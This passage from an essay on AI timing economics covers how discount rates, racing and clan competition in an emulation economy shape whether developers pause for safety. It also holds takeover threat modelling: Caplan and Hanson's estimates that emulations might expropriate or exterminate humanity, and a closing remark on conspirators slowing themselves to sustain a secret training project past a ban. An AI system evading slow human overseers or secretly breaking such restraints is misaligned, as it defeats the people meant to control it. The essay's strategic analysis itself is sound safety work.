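A firm with nothing to lose would never wait, even if a month's work would make its AI completely safe, while a rich clan would wait for a small improvement in safety. High interest rates are therefore dangerous mainly because of newcomers and anyone gambling with borrowed money.

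This calculation exaggerates the cost of delay for general AI, because a prize that is a share of all jobs grows with the economy. What matters then is how far the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses a standard formula:

r = p + ag.

Here r is the return on capital, p is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of their consumption and a is their aversion to risk. He puts p at about 3 percent a year and a at about 1. If a is exactly 1 and investors' consumption grows as fast as the economy, r exceeds the economy's growth rate by p. If a prize also grows with the economy, delaying it by a month then reduces its present value by only a quarter of a percent.

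That assumes the investors live at human speed. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed and discounting the future by 3 percent per subjective year would discount a prize by 92 percent over one calendar month. Delaying the prize would greatly reduce its value to such an investor, even though the prize grew as fast as the economy.

Hanson pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast emulations. If an emulation experiences a month as 83 years, money that doubles every month grows by only about 0.8 percent per subjective year. An emulation with ordinary human impatience would rather spend its money than save at that rate. Hanson added that if faster emulations made wealth grow faster, market interest rates would rise with their speed, and slower people would be much more tempted to save.

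Humans, slow retirees and unusually patient clans would therefore tend to end up owning the capital. Their patience would set the market interest rate, so a developer that could sell shares at a fair price would lose very little value by waiting. A secret laboratory would find it harder to get a fair price, because outsiders couldn't tell what its shares were worth.

Even patient owners would have to worry that someone else would finish first. Hanson's 1998 essay explains that this shortens the wait because nobody has a long-term right to projects such as developing a new kind of car or colonising the Moon. Someone therefore starts as soon as the project promises a competitive return. The return might be far higher if everyone waited, but the race to be first eliminates that extra gain.

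Suppose AI built today would be worth 1.1 times its cost after allowing for interest and the risk of an accident, while AI built two months later would be worth five times. A firm with the exclusive right to build it would wait. If no firm had that right, each would start now or expect a rival to. Governments could remove this reason for haste by licensing a single developer, but that would give one firm control of the most valuable technology in the economy.

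### Would long-lived minds be more careful?

Salamon suggests that digital minds might take fewer risks and think further ahead because they are potentially immortal. They might also take the dangers of the next radical technological change more seriously because they would have already lived through one.

Mortality gives people a reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. An emulation with good backups and secure hardware doesn't have that fatal condition, so it has less reason to take the risk.

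*Superintelligence 27* argues that humans who care mainly about people now alive should fear catastrophe more once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life. Retired humans in an emulation economy might have that chance, since some could pay to have their own brains scanned. Even those who couldn't afford a scan would lose little by waiting a month. Someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year has about a 1-in-1,200 chance of dying in a month, so a month's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than that.

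Most working emulations wouldn't be immortal in practice. Many would be copies made for a few hours' work, and the rest could lose their hardware if they lost their jobs. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a disaster next month would be 83 subjective years away. At a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year, it would give that disaster only 8 percent of the weight of one today.

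Emulations might be more patient than that. Rogers (1994) calculated in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* that evolution should have given humans a discount rate of about 2 percent a year, with young adults discounting the future faster than their elders. Hanson expects most emulations to be subjectively 50 or older, and thinks age would make them more conscientious and fonder of peace. But even at 2 percent, a disaster a month away would count only about a fifth as much as one today.

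In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that even immortals can put the short run first. He suggests letting slower emulations control long-term decisions, because they would naturally take a longer view. For an overseer running at human speed, a disaster next month is only a month away. But if she took eight hours to consider a question, researchers running 1,000 times faster would wait 11 subjective months for her answer. Slow overseers could set a minimum testing period or approve a final release, but they couldn't settle everyday laboratory disputes.

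Competition might also favour patient emulations. Hanson (1997) explains in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, that because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, evolution favours parents who value a benefit to their child half as much as the same benefit to themselves. A copy inherits everything, so competition among copies should favour those that hardly discount the future at all. It should also favour logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. Hanson expected this to produce "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" with accurate beliefs about the odds.

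In a later message, Hanson said this patience would come from reproducing without sex, not from immortality. If he is right, even an emulation that lasted an afternoon might care about its clan's distant future, so Salamon's conclusion doesn't depend on long individual lives. But patience wouldn't slow the economy, because patient investors reinvest most of what they earn. Hanson noted that the same models predict growth "as fast as possible".

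The prediction about risk also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose an AI project has a 90 percent chance of tripling whatever a clan invests and a 10 percent chance of losing it all. A clan with logarithmic utility would invest 85 percent of its wealth. Over many such gambles, it would outlast clans that invested everything, because the first failure would ruin those clans.

If a failure would instead kill everyone, the reserve doesn't help, because the careful clan dies along with the reckless one. If the project succeeds, the reckless clan has three times its original wealth and the careful one has 2.7 times. Competition would therefore favor clans that are careful about private losses but reckless about shared disasters, and an accident with de novo AI could easily be a shared disaster.

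Some successful clans might still be cautious. The decision to build powerful de novo AI might come only once, before competition had time to reward clans that risked extinction. The clans making it would have grown rich by managing private risks well, and the patient ones would see a very large future at stake. They could conclude that they should hold back, even though they had never been selected for how they handled such a risk. This is probably the best reason to expect caution from an emulation's character, but it helps only if those clans control the leading laboratories.

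Bostrom argues that AI is easier to control when its controllers are nearly as capable. More capable controllers might also need less time to make it safe. If emulations could do a month's safety work in a week, a fixed prize would keep 85 percent of its value during the delay instead of half. A firm with no existing wealth would then wait if the extra work raised the chance of safety from 70 percent to more than 82 percent. But a smaller gap in capability might also make the AI safer to begin with. If the firm already thought its AI was 95 percent likely to be safe, a week's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made the AI completely safe.

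### A hundred generations in a year

Caution among the first emulations might not last, because many subjective generations would pass in a single calendar year. Caplan raised this problem in a dispute with Hanson about whether emulations would rob or kill ordinary humans. Hanson thought it was "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world. In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan repeated his calculation that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40 percent.

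If q is the chance in each generation and n is the number of generations, the total chance is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Caplan's figure needs about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, the result depends on how long a generation lasts:

| Subjective length of a generation | Generations in a calendar year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
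| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He said that having a reasonable hope was quite different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the era ended, which might be in a year or two. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees, only whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

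Caplan and Hanson debated in public that October. Caplan wrote afterward on Econlib (2016) that Hanson eventually admitted to a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant to say "at most" 30 percent and wasn't sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30 percent is close to Caplan's figure.

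The weak point in Caplan's calculation is its assumption that each generation is an independent gamble. Suppose instead that nine out of ten emulation societies have laws and habits that would never allow expropriation, while in the tenth the chance is 5 percent per generation. The average chance in the first generation is still 0.5 percent, but the average chance of expropriation at some point in 100 generations is only about 10 percent. Each generation the safeguards survive is evidence that they are strong, so the danger falls over time. But a society whose members or economy changed greatly would have less reason to trust its early record.

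Restraint on de novo AI would probably be harder to sustain than restraint towards humans, because every generation would contain firms that could profit from breaking it. Suppose each generation lasts 25 subjective years and has a 5 percent chance of breaking the restraint. The chance of failure would then be 16 percent for a one-month pause and 87 percent for a one-year pause. If the economy doubled every two years, a pause lasting one doubling would almost certainly fail.

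Physical delays would make the ban somewhat harder to break. If training a large model took three months, conspirators running at that speed would have to sustain a secret project for 250 subjective years. But they could slow themselves to human speed while the computers ran, and experience the wait as three months.
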